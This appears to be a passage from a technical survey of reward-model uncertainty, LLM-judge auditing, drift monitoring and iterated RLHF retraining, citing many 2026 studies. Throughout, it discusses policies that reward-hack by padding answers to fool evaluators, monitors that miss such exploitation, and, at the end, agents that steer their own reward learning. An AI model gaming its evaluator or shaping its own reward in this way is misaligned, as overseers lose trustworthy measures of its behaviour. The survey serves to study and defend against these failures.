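### Disagreement between evaluators

The usual warning comes from an *ensemble*, a set of evaluators trained for the same task from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. If they give an answer similar scores, the developer has more reason to trust the score than if they disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods for reward models, takes the members' average score r and the standard deviation u of their scores, and computes

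lower bound = r − β · u

upper bound = r + β · u

where β sets how cautious the bounds are. Suppose five reward models score one research plan at 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.3, and another at 0.4, 0.8, 1.8, 1.9 and 2.6. The second plan has the higher average, 1.5 compared with 1.2. But its standard deviation is 0.89, compared with 0.07 for the first, so with β at 2 its lower bound is −0.28 and the first plan's is 1.06. A policy trained on lower bounds would favour the first plan. Some developers instead discard answers with a high u, so that those answers have no influence on training.

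Preference training determines only the differences between scores, so one member may score every answer 10 points higher than another. The standard deviation would then be large even though the two rank every pair of answers the same way. *RewardUQ* avoids this with a training term that keeps each member's scores centred on zero.

Training several complete language models is expensive. One cheaper version trains 20 small scoring networks on top of a single frozen language model. Another trains eight sets of small adjustments to the model, and a third switches off random parts of one model and compares the 20 resulting scores. A Bayesian version needs only one linear scorer and computes the uncertainty as

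u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

The language model represents the prompt and answer as a list of numbers, z, and the matrix H adds up how the two answers in each training pair differed. The uncertainty is high when z points in a direction in which the paired training answers hardly differed, because the training data did little to determine the score there.

*RewardUQ* compared these four versions on RewardBench after training them on three preference datasets ranging from about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs. No version was consistently best. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most, and starting from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs helped a great deal. For two representative models, the calibration error was below 0.1 for the predicted preferences and below 0.01 for their bounds. The error for the bounds is easier to keep low because it counts only cases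 where the observed frequency lies outside them, so an evaluator that gave every pair bounds of 0 and 1 would have an error of zero.

RewardBench differs from the training data, so this test involved some distribution shift. But no policy was trained against these reward models, so the results don't show whether the uncertainty rises when a policy finds a kind of answer that the reward model overrates.

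Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, did train agents against a flawed reward, though in much simpler settings. The method lowers the reward when the members of an ensemble disagree or when human annotators do. In small grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, it reduced incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The annotators were simulated, and the experiments included no language models. The method also assumes that disagreement is high wherever the reward is badly wrong.

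### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a single reward model that predicts a range for the score a human would give. They set the width of the range by *conformal prediction*, which uses labelled answers kept out of training.

The reward model first divides the scale into intervals that should each contain the human score equally often. For each held-out answer, Pan and colleagues count how many neighbouring intervals are needed to cover the human score, using the narrowest block of each size. They choose the count that is large enough for 90% of the held-out answers, which is the 900th smallest count if there are 999 answers. The predicted range for a new answer is the narrowest block with that many intervals.

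If the new answer comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its range contains the human score at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor reward model, though the ranges must be wider.

To use the ranges in GRPO, Pan and colleagues convert each width into a noise variance and multiply the answer's advantage by

weight = signal / (signal + noise)

where the signal is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise. They also divide by the square root of the signal instead of the ordinary standard deviation. In their illustration, a user asks for a brief tip, and the reward model gives 8 to a concise answer and 20 to a padded one. The group of four answers averages 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the padded answer an advantage of 1.66 and the concise one −0.15.

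Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for the other three. The formula then reduces the padded answer's advantage to about 0.40. But the concise answer's advantage becomes −0.22, slightly lower than before, because the padded answer's score still counts in full towards the group average. The weighting limits how strongly training reinforces an overrated answer, but it does not correct the advantages of the good ones.

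The reported experiments test only the reward model. The table shows how much of the variation in human scores each method explained (R²) on the half of the test answers to which it assigned the lowest uncertainty.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best alternative on each dataset | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
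| Pan and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The uncertainty estimates clearly helped to find reliable scores on familiar data, but they were only slightly better than the best alternative. Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but their reported results include no policy training. They acknowledge that the held-out answers come from the training distribution and that a severe shift away from it during optimisation may make the uncertainty ranges unreliable.

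The guarantee can fail badly under such a shift. Suppose 1% of the held-out plans are padded, and the ranges contain the human score for 91% of ordinary plans but for none of the padded ones. Overall coverage is 90%, which meets the guarantee. If training raises the share of padded plans to 60%, coverage falls to 36%, but the predicted ranges for each kind of plan look the same as before.

### Why agreement can be misleading

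Disagreement among the members of an ensemble cannot reveal an error they all make, because a shared error doesn't make their scores differ. If every member has learned to reward plans that look thorough, for example, they will all overrate a padded plan by similar amounts, and their agreement will look like certainty.

Members of an ensemble often have the same training data, so they tend to learn the same shortcuts. Small scoring networks built on one frozen language model also share its representation of the text. If a padded plan and a sound one look alike in that representation, none of the networks can tell them apart. This may be why Choudhury's reward models for the household game all gave rising scores while the agent's real success fell. *RewardUQ* cites a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, who concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

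Juries of LLM judges have the same weakness. If the errors of K judges all have correlation ρ with one another, averaging their scores reduces the error variance only as much as averaging

K / (1 + (K − 1) · ρ)

independent judges would. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated these correlations from repeated votes by the same judge on LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately tricky pairs. For Qwen3 judges ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97, so by this formula five votes were worth about 1.02 to 1.05 independent ones. For MiniMax judges it was 0.66 to 0.71, which makes five votes worth about 1.3 or 1.4.

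Majority voting barely changed accuracy. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five. Repeated votes by one model should be more alike than votes by different models, but juries from several model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. A developer can therefore treat disagreement among votes as a warning, but can't rely on agreement to show that the evaluator still works.

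### Auditing with labelled answers

A labelled audit can expose errors that all the evaluators share. The developer draws a random sample of current answers, has people label it, and uses the difference between the judge's verdicts and theirs to correct the judge's overall result. This is *prediction-powered inference*. In the notation of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and

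estimate = judge's pass rate on all answers − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on labelled answers

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People label another 200 answers from the same traffic, and the judge passes 12 percentage points more of them than people do. The corrected estimate of the pass rate for the 10,000 answers is 80% − 12% = 68%.

The 95% error margin is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n + v/m)

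where p is the judge's pass rate on the n unlabelled answers, and v is the variance of the differences on the m labelled ones. A gap of 12 points on 200 answers is 24 answers. If all the judge's errors are passes that people would have failed, v is 0.12 − 0.12² = 0.106, and the margin is ±4.6 points. The true pass rate then probably lies between 63% and 73%.

The same gap could come from 34 wrong passes and 10 wrong fails. Then v is 0.22 − 0.12² = 0.206, and the margin grows to ±6.3 points. The 200 human labels alone would give ±6.5 points, so such an erratic judge barely narrows the margin. PPI++, a variant of the method, gives less weight to a judge whose verdicts follow human labels poorly. With the best weight, the margin would be ±5.8 points.

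Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. The raw 80% is wrong, even though the developer could report it with a sampling error of only ±0.8 points.

### Which estimates survive a change in traffic?

The correction of 12 points belongs to the traffic from which the labels came. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, examine what happens when a developer keeps using the old labels after the share of good answers has changed. They recommend an older correction from medical testing, the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

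estimate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where q₁ is the share of good answers that the judge passes and q₀ is the share of bad answers that it fails. If all 24 errors in the example are wrong passes, the labelled sample has 136 good answers, which the judge passed, and 64 bad ones, of which it failed 40. So q₁ is 1, q₀ is 0.625, and the estimate is again 68%.

Now suppose the product gets worse and only 40% of its answers are good, while the judge still passes every good answer and 37.5% of the bad ones. The pass rate falls to 62.5%. The table shows the result each method would give if the developer kept the old labels.

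| Method | What must stay the same | Estimate (truth: 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | Wrong passes and wrong fails must balance | 62.5% |
| Old human labels alone | Share of good answers | 68% |
| Prediction-powered inference | Judge's average overrating | 50.5% |
| Conditional calibration | Share of good answers among passes and among fails | 53.1% |
| Rogan-Gladen | Judge's error rates on good and on bad answers | 40% |

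In simulations where the share of good answers changed, Lee and colleagues likewise found that only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. They set up the simulations so that the estimate's assumption held, as it does in the example.

Training against a judge is likely to break that assumption. If the policy learns to write padded plans that fool the judge, the judge may pass 75% of bad answers instead of 37.5%. If 40% of answers are good, it then passes 85% of all answers, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate is 76%, further from the true 40% than the prediction-powered estimate of 73%. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1 (Youden's J), which is 0.625 here, so it magnifies any mistake about the error rates, and it does so more when the judge is weaker.

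*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a judge ranked two real models in the wrong order. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, with a J of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. The raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3).

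PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly identified Gemma as the better model. It estimated a lead of 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 still did not include the true difference. On mathematics questions, where the models performed almost equally and the judge's J was 0.40 for one and 0.52 for the other, the PPI++ estimate was within about a point of the true difference. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before relying on any correction. During training, that means measuring J again as the policy changes.

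Even without any shift, Rogan-Gladen is less precise than prediction-powered inference, the other main correction. Chen and colleagues prove that its variance is higher in large samples, and in the original example its margin of error is ±6.2 points instead of ±4.6. A developer who can label a random sample of current traffic should therefore prefer the prediction-powered estimate.

### What a new judge changes

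Labels also go out of date when the judge changes, because the correction measured for one judge does not apply to its successor. Yang and colleagues kept the answers fixed and used four sets of human judgments to compare judges from two model families, Qwen3 (1.7 to 32 billion parameters) and MiniMax (successive releases from M2 to M2.7).

Of the upgrades tested, only the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B reliably made the judge more accurate, raising its accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%. No judge was best on all four datasets, and the 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the smallest one on two of them. Between neighbouring MiniMax releases, accuracy on pairs differed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

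Biases also varied between judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge reversed its verdict on 32% of LLMBar pairs when the two answers swapped places, compared with 12–15% for the MiniMax judges. A meaningless padding phrase also swayed the small judge far more often.

### Anchors and the running test

Li uses the anchor set, with its frozen human labels, to decide whether the product or the judge has changed. A quality monitor tracks drops in the judge's scores on current answers, while a second test monitors the judge on the anchors.

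Before monitoring starts, the judge scores all the anchors, and its average difference from the human labels becomes the baseline. The judge doesn't have to agree with people at this stage, because the test only looks for changes in the difference. After every fifth answer from the product, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor. With scores between 0 and 1, the gap is

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

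The test then works like a series of bets that the gap has moved. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

1 + λ · (g₀ − g)

where g₀ is the baseline and λ is the stake, which may depend only on earlier anchors. This bet gains when the judge becomes harsher, and a mirror-image bet gains when it becomes more lenient.

If the judge has not changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the wealth does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. Li's first dataset has five scoring criteria and each gets two bets, one in each direction, for ten bets in total. If the alarm is set at 100, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 10%, no matter how often the developer looks or when monitoring stops.

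Suppose an update makes the judge score every anchor 0.2 lower, so that g drops by 0.1. If g were otherwise constant and λ were 1, the wealth would grow by 10% per anchor and pass 100 after 49 anchors, or 245 product answers. Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, which slows the growth.

People usually run a standard significance test on a recent window of scores every time a new score arrives. Each run has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one grows over hundreds of runs. Li compared both tests with a third, the Page-Hinkley detector, after tuning its threshold on separate streams without drift. The comparison used chatbot answers from HelpSteer2 and summaries of Reddit posts from TL;DR. The judge change was an actual switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash.

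| Test | False alarms without drift: HelpSteer2 | False alarms without drift: TL;DR | Switch detected: HelpSteer2 | Switch detected: TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 3% | 3% | 97% | 83% |
| Rolling significance test | 75% | 67% | 73% | 83% |
| Page-Hinkley detector | 8% | 3% | 8% | 40% |

The rolling test is too unreliable to use because it usually raises an alarm even when nothing has changed. The Page-Hinkley detector controls false alarms but misses most of these small changes.

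### Product or judge?

Li combines the two alarms with a *guard window*, a waiting period after an alarm from the quality monitor. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within the guard window, the verdict is that the judge changed. If the quality monitor raises an alarm and the anchor test raises none before the window ends, the verdict is that the product got worse. If neither raises an alarm, the verdict is no drift.

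A worse product cannot change the judge's scores on the anchors, so if only the product has changed, a "judge" verdict is a false alarm, which has at most a 10% chance of occurring. When both the product and the judge have changed, the rule deliberately reports only the judge, because the judge's scores on the product are no longer trustworthy.

With 200 anchors, the procedure correctly attributed the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 on TL;DR, where it raised no alarm in the other ten. Two of the 60 alarms apparently came before the switch, which would explain the 97% in the table. The median delay was about 500 product answers. With only 50 anchors, and rescoring after every twentieth answer instead of every fifth, the procedure detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

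No run wrongly attributed the effect of this switch to the product, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the new judge gave higher scores on average and the quality monitor detects only falls in scores. A harder test used the same model with a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered most scores. The table shows how many of 120 runs wrongly attributed the effect to the product. In half of these runs, the product had also got worse.

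| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 answers | 29 | 5 |
| 150 answers | 18 | 1 |
| 300 answers | 10 | 0 |

Errors occur when the quality monitor reacts to the harsher scores long before the anchor test does. A longer window gives the anchor test more time to detect the change but delays the verdict. The stricter prompt lowered scores more on TL;DR, so the anchor test reacted sooner there. When Li used sparse anchors with a large artificial shift, the verdict named the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR, even though only the judge had changed.

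The procedure costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer, because a cheaper judge does most of the scoring. It detected real falls in product quality in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. The judge changes were real, but Li assembled the streams of 1,200 answers from existing datasets, so detection delays in an actual product could differ.

The anchor test can also miss some changes in the judge. It tracks the average gap on each criterion, so if an update raised some scores and lowered others by the same amount, many answers would change rank without triggering an alarm. A developer can catch this by also comparing the old and new scores of each anchor. Li pools the anchors across topics, so the test would be slow to detect a change that affects only one topic, such as code.

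### What frozen anchors cannot show

Suppose the judge has always overrated padding and stays the same while the policy learns to pad its research plans. The anchor plans predate this training, so the judge's scores on them don't change. Its scores on current plans rise, so the quality monitor doesn't flag a problem either. Neither test can detect that the judge is overrating the new plans.

Comparing a judge with the anchors' frozen labels also won't reveal a change in people's standards, because a judge that follows the old standard will still match those labels. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically.

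| What changed | Judge's scores on current answers | Gap on frozen anchors | Fresh labels on current answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers got worse | Fall | Same | Fall as well |
| The judge became harsher | Fall | Moves | Same as before |
| The policy learned to fool the judge | Rise | Same | Lower than the judge's scores |
| People's standards rose | Same | Same | Lower than before |

Only fresh labels on current answers can expose the last two problems. Small samples are enough to detect large errors. If the judge's only errors are passing answers that should fail, two audits of 200 answers each are just enough to tell whether it overrates by 12 points or by 20. A developer who repeats the audit every week and checks for a change each time will accumulate false alarms, as with the rolling test, and can use a betting test here too.

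A random sample may contain very few of the answers that cause trouble. If a new type of request makes up 2% of traffic, only about four of 200 randomly labeled answers will be responses to it. Similarly, when Li's quality monitor pooled all topics, it never detected a mild fall in quality confined to one topic, even with the strong judge scoring 30% of the answers. Monitoring each topic separately detected such falls on the same budget. This suggests sampling each type of request separately for labeling, then weighting each type's results by its share of traffic.

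Ensembles can help decide which answers should get extra labels, since scores are more likely to be unreliable when the members disagree. But part of the sample should still be random, because answers that every member scores too high can look like the safest ones to skip.

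## Does retraining the evaluator on fresh labels keep it reliable?

If an evaluator overrates the policy's current answers, a developer can retrain it on the labels that exposed the problem. Iterated RLHF makes retraining routine. In each round, the developer samples answers from the current policy, has people compare them, retrains the reward model on the comparisons, and trains the policy against the new reward model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a version in which each round adds one comparison to the dataset and the reward model learns from the whole set.

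Labeling fresh answers is useful because training makes the evaluator's mistakes common. In the earlier example with padded research plans, a hundred labels on the starting policy's plans would probably miss the mistake, while a hundred labels on plans that were each chosen from 1,024 samples would include about 64 examples of it.

Regular updating dates back to at least 2022, when Bai, Jones and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that updating is needed because the first reward model learns from the starting policy's answers, which mostly deserve low rewards, so its scores become unreliable in the high range that training reaches later. Repeated labelling helps but is slow and expensive.

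### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues ran the most systematic test of the retraining loop. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, replaced the human labellers and measured the gold reward. In each of four rounds, this larger model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

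They varied three decisions that a developer has to make in every round.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the reward model? | The latest round's; an equal-sized sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled |
| Which scores train the policy? | The latest reward model's; the average or the lowest score from all reward models so far; scores from one model with averaged weights |
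| Where does the policy start? | From the original policy; from the latest trained policy; from a blend of the last round's start and end points |

Retraining clearly helped. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence with each way of combining the comparisons, provided the policy restarted from its original version.

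Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Part of the advantage came from quantity, since the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round and the others had 1,000. But the reward model trained only on the latest comparisons also beat the first round's, with the same number of comparisons, and the policies trained against the two started from the same place. The two reward models differed mainly in which policy had written the answers they were trained on. This is good evidence that fresh answers help in themselves, although it rests on four runs instead of eight.

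Combining old and new reward models gave little benefit at 70 million parameters. At 160 million, using the average or lowest of their scores worked almost as well by the fourth round as pooling the data, but this requires the developer to run every reward model during training.

Results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice because it discarded any bad behaviour learned in the previous round. When each round continued from the latest policy, early overoptimisation was hard to undo, and the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending improved steadily on average but did not fix the worst runs. The drawback of restarting is that each round has to relearn what the previous one achieved.

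Improvement levelled off after three rounds, and every combination still showed some overoptimisation after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. The two distributions were closest when the policy wrote answers like those in the labelled data, and they diverged again as its answers became less like that data. Retraining therefore widened the range of answers on which the evaluator was reliable, but further training could still move the policy outside that range.

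A reward model is *performatively stable* if a developer who trains a policy against it, labels the new answers and retrains the reward model on them gets the same reward model back. Repeated retraining provably reaches a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO generally breaks this condition, because a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different policy.

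One simulated labeller supplied every label and also graded the results, so the experiment did not include disagreement between people or changing standards. The models were also very small compared with current ones.

### When retraining leaves the error in place

Retraining an evaluator on correct labels does not always make it reliable. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces those errors. In small experiments, they found this especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Such a model cannot fit every answer, and retraining fits it to the answers the policy now writes while worsening its fit to others.

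They trace the problem to what ordinary training ignores. The policy's answers become the reward model's next training data, so they affect future scores as well as current ones. A policy that took this into account would maximise a different reward. In the simplest version of their model, labellers give each answer its true quality U, and the reward model minimises squared error. The formula then works out to

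effective reward = R − k · (R − U)

where R is the current score and k measures how far a correction to this answer would spread to the policy's other answers. A padded plan with a score of 1 and a quality of 0.1 has an effective reward of 0.55 when k is 0.5. A good plan that the evaluator correctly scores at 0.8 keeps its 0.8, so the policy would prefer it.

Gauthier and colleagues added an approximation of this correction to the policy's training. It prevented the collapse in controlled simulations and in training runs with Llama-3.2-1B. The correction assumes that labellers recognise the padding in the plan.

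*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested iterated RLHF on a bias that training had amplified until nearly all the policy's answers showed it. In each round, GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts. The researchers added these comparisons to the old ones, retrained the reward model, and restarted the policy from its original version. Later rounds suppressed the bias, but the policy's win rate also improved less.

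The new data diluted the bias more than it corrected it. If 95% of answers show a bias, about 90% of random pairs contain two biased answers, and comparing those answers gives no information about whether the bias is good or bad. Only 9.5% of pairs contain one biased and one unbiased answer. A developer needs such pairs to teach the evaluator that padding is a fault, but a policy that has learned to pad everything will rarely produce them. Older versions of the policy can supply the unpadded plans.

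### Executed outcomes and judge labels

Reddy M and Karmakar tested whether the source of the fresh labels matters. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with unit tests, in four runs that differed only in the reward. The first run used a simple reward model that judged programs by surface features and code structure without running them. They fitted it to 1,600 programs from the untrained policy, along with their test results, and then froze it. In the second run, they refitted the same reward model every 25 steps after executing 10% of the programs from that period. The third run followed the same schedule, but an LLM judge estimated the test results instead. In the fourth, the reward came directly from running the tests.

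Every run logged the real test results, whether or not training used them. The table gives averages over the last 25 steps, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best average each run reached at any point.

| Reward | Proxy reward at end | Test result at end | Best test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Refitted on judge labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Refitted on executed programs | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
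| Direct execution | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With a frozen reward model, the proxy reward rose from 0.442 to 0.615 while the test result fell from its peak of 0.617 to 0.063. The policy ended up writing fragments of about 17 tokens. When the reward model was retrained on labels from executing programs, the policy's programs kept an ordinary length of about 44 tokens. The final test result was 86% of the result with direct execution, with about a tenth as many executions.

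Retraining on executed labels beat retraining on judge labels by 0.109. The judge's estimates differed from the real results by 0.32 on average, so the reward model learned some of the judge's mistakes at each refit. Even so, the run with judge labels ended far above the run with a frozen reward model, which got no fresh labels.

Each reward had only one run with one random seed, so the size of these differences is uncertain. Even under direct execution, the test result ended 0.227 below its best level. An error in the reward model cannot explain that drop, but unstable training or a harder mix of problems might. Since results can vary that much within a single run, the 0.109 difference could be partly luck. Luck is a much weaker explanation for the collapse of the frozen run, because its programs had visibly degenerated.

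The reward model was deliberately weak, so it was easy to exploit and took little compute to refit. The tasks were short coding problems that tests could check automatically. Open-ended work has no such tests, so developers would often have to choose between judge labels and slow human labels.

Reddy M and Karmakar had predicted that the reward model's average error on newly executed programs would predict overrating, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5. Over 15 refits, the correlation was 0.06. This may be partly because they averaged the size of the errors regardless of direction, while the gap they wanted to predict was the average score minus the average test result. A reward model that overrates half the programs by 0.3 and underrates the other half by 0.3 has an average error of 0.3 but no gap. The signed difference used in prediction-powered inference would distinguish this case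 from one where the model overrates every program by 0.3.

How the evaluator is updated also matters. In a separate experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, showing it a record of its own past errors raised its average error from 0.352 to 0.397. A small model trained on the judge's scores, features of the code and the test results reduced the error to 0.146. Neither method led to better programs, because the judge's first choice was already perfect on 34 of the 40 problems.

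Retraining also can't teach an evaluator judgments that it is too simple to learn. In the artificial programming language, Reddy M and Karmakar had search procedures look for programs that the evaluator scored highly. A frozen evaluator overrated the results by 0.26 to 0.28. Retraining during the search cut this to between 0 and 0.04, even for a procedure that detected each update and moved to programs unlike any labeled ones. For that procedure, retraining raised true quality from 0.206 to 0.279, while searches guided by actually running the programs reached 0.59 to 0.68.

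### Which answers to label

A developer with a limited budget can label random answers, answers on which evaluators disagree, or the answers the evaluator currently ranks highest. Labeling the top-ranked answers targets those where overrating does the most damage. Reddy M and Karmakar compared these options by measuring the quality of the evaluator's choices as a fraction of the quality of a perfect judge's choices, averaged over different numbers of samples.

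In the small artificial language, 150 labels on top-ranked programs gave a score of 0.617, while 1,500 labels on random ones gave 0.595. The same tenfold reduction in labels appeared in the larger language. Labelling programs on which several evaluators disagreed gave 0.587, barely better than the 0.579 from choosing at random, while labelling top-ranked programs gave 0.664. This fits the earlier point that ensemble members can share errors.

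The advantage disappeared on real Python code. With 720 labels, labelling top-ranked programs gave 0.147, labelling random programs 0.170, and labelling an even mixture 0.148. In the artificial languages, each task had its own evaluator, while the Python evaluator had to score programs for problems on which it had no labels. Reddy M and Karmakar suspect that labels on top-ranked programs correct the scores of similar programs but make the overall ranking worse, though they have not tested this. The Python results were poor with all three ways of choosing labels, but the Python test is closer to the situation of a reward model, which also has to score answers to new prompts.

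Fresh labels can miss good answers as well as bad ones. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that sampling from the policy may never produce answers that the policy gives very low probability. If one plan in 10,000 uses an excellent new approach, 1,000 comparisons of two plans each have only an 18% chance of including it. If they miss it, the evaluator doesn't learn to reward the approach, and training doesn't lead the policy to use it more often.

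Methods for *optimistic exploration* address this by favouring answers that might turn out to be good. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which the developer trains the reward model both to fit the comparisons and to assign a high reward to the best possible policy. Answers that no comparison has ruled out can then keep high scores, which draws the policy towards them. This is the opposite of training on the lower bound of an ensemble's scores, and the right choice depends on whether more labels are coming. If they are, a wrongly high score misleads the policy for only one round before new labels correct it. If the evaluator is frozen, the error remains, so the lower bound is safer.

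### How often to refresh

The refresh intervals in these studies range from 25 steps to 6,000. Neither Wolf and colleagues nor Reddy M and Karmakar varied the interval, so their results do not show which is best. Short intervals limit how long a policy can exploit one mistake, but if the total number of labels is fixed, they leave fewer for each update. Frequent updates are hard to sustain with expert labels. At the pace of the research-plan study, one of Wolf and colleagues' rounds would take 750 hours. More labels bring diminishing returns, since even under ideal conditions the attainable gain grows only with the square root of log M.

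Refreshing labels can waste effort if little has changed. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether a certain edit to a prompt would change their answer. The labels came from running the original model, so training could in principle make them out of date. To check, they regenerated 100 or 1,000 labels at a time from the current model, every 30, 62 or 125 training steps.

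When Zeng and colleagues used supervised training on Llama-3.1-8B with their best answer format, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.731 without refreshed labels and between 0.718 and 0.725 with them. Refreshing the labels added 25–60% to the running time. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the model's behaviour had changed too little in about 250 steps for new labels to differ usefully from old ones. With a simpler answer format, two of the refresh schedules improved the predictions and the others made them worse. In a similar test with reinforcement learning, every schedule lowered AUROC, from 0.700 to between 0.506 and 0.665.

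These labels described a model's behaviour, not the quality of an answer, so the comparison with reward models is limited. An old label about behaviour can become false when the model changes, whereas an old human judgment that one story is better than another remains true unless people's standards change. In a reward model's data, the selection of answers goes out of date rather than the judgments, which helps explain why Wolf and colleagues gained from keeping all their old comparisons.

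Retraining when the policy's behaviour changes would therefore be more sensible than retraining at fixed intervals. The developer can run the small labelled audits described earlier and collect a full round of labels when the evaluator's error grows. No experiment here tested such a rule, and the failed alarm in the coding runs shows that developers need to choose the warning signal carefully.

### Updating without new labels

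Some methods update the reward model at every step and collect no labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers the policy computes internally while processing an answer. The paper reports that these states were more alike for answers with the same preference label than for answers with different labels. As the policy changes, its hidden states change too, so the reward model receives some information about the shift.

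At each step, the policy generates a group of answers and the reward model scores them. After the policy updates, the reward model is trained to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. A second training term spreads out the scores within the group. Training updates only the final scoring layer and a small component that reads the hidden states, which keeps the overhead low. The hidden states have little influence on the score at first and more as training continues.

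The table shows win rates after training with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average of the others in its group. The chat win rates are for LLaMA3-8B and are adjusted for length. The summaries come from a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

| Reward model during training | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
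| Trained further on labelled pairs, then frozen | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own scores | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

R2M did best on both tasks. In the LLaMA3 experiment, the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. The hidden states seem to matter, because updating the scoring layer without them helped on chat but hurt on summaries. When they were replaced with random noise, the chat win rate was only 25.4%.

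None of this grounds the reward model, since its own scores decide which answer counts as the winner. If it gives a padded plan the highest score in the group, the update strengthens its preference for that plan. The hidden states may help it use information it already has, but they contain no independent assessment of the plan. Huang and colleagues also found that R2M moved the policy further from its starting point. They read the higher win rates as evidence that R2M resists overoptimisation, but they did not track a gold reward through a long run to see whether it eventually fell. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a similar method that filters out ambiguous answers before each update, and the same objection applies to it.

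### Can a system steer its own reward learning?

Retraining gives the policy some influence over its future reward, because its behaviour shapes the training data. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn their reward function while maximising it. Their example is a child who is choosing between two careers and will adopt whichever goal a parent recommends. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". A child who wants the highest reward will therefore ask the mother, which amounts to choosing the goal instead of learning it.

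The child would ask the mother even if doing so carried a penalty of 1 whichever career is right, because asking her would still bring 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. Asking her is then the worse choice under either goal alone.

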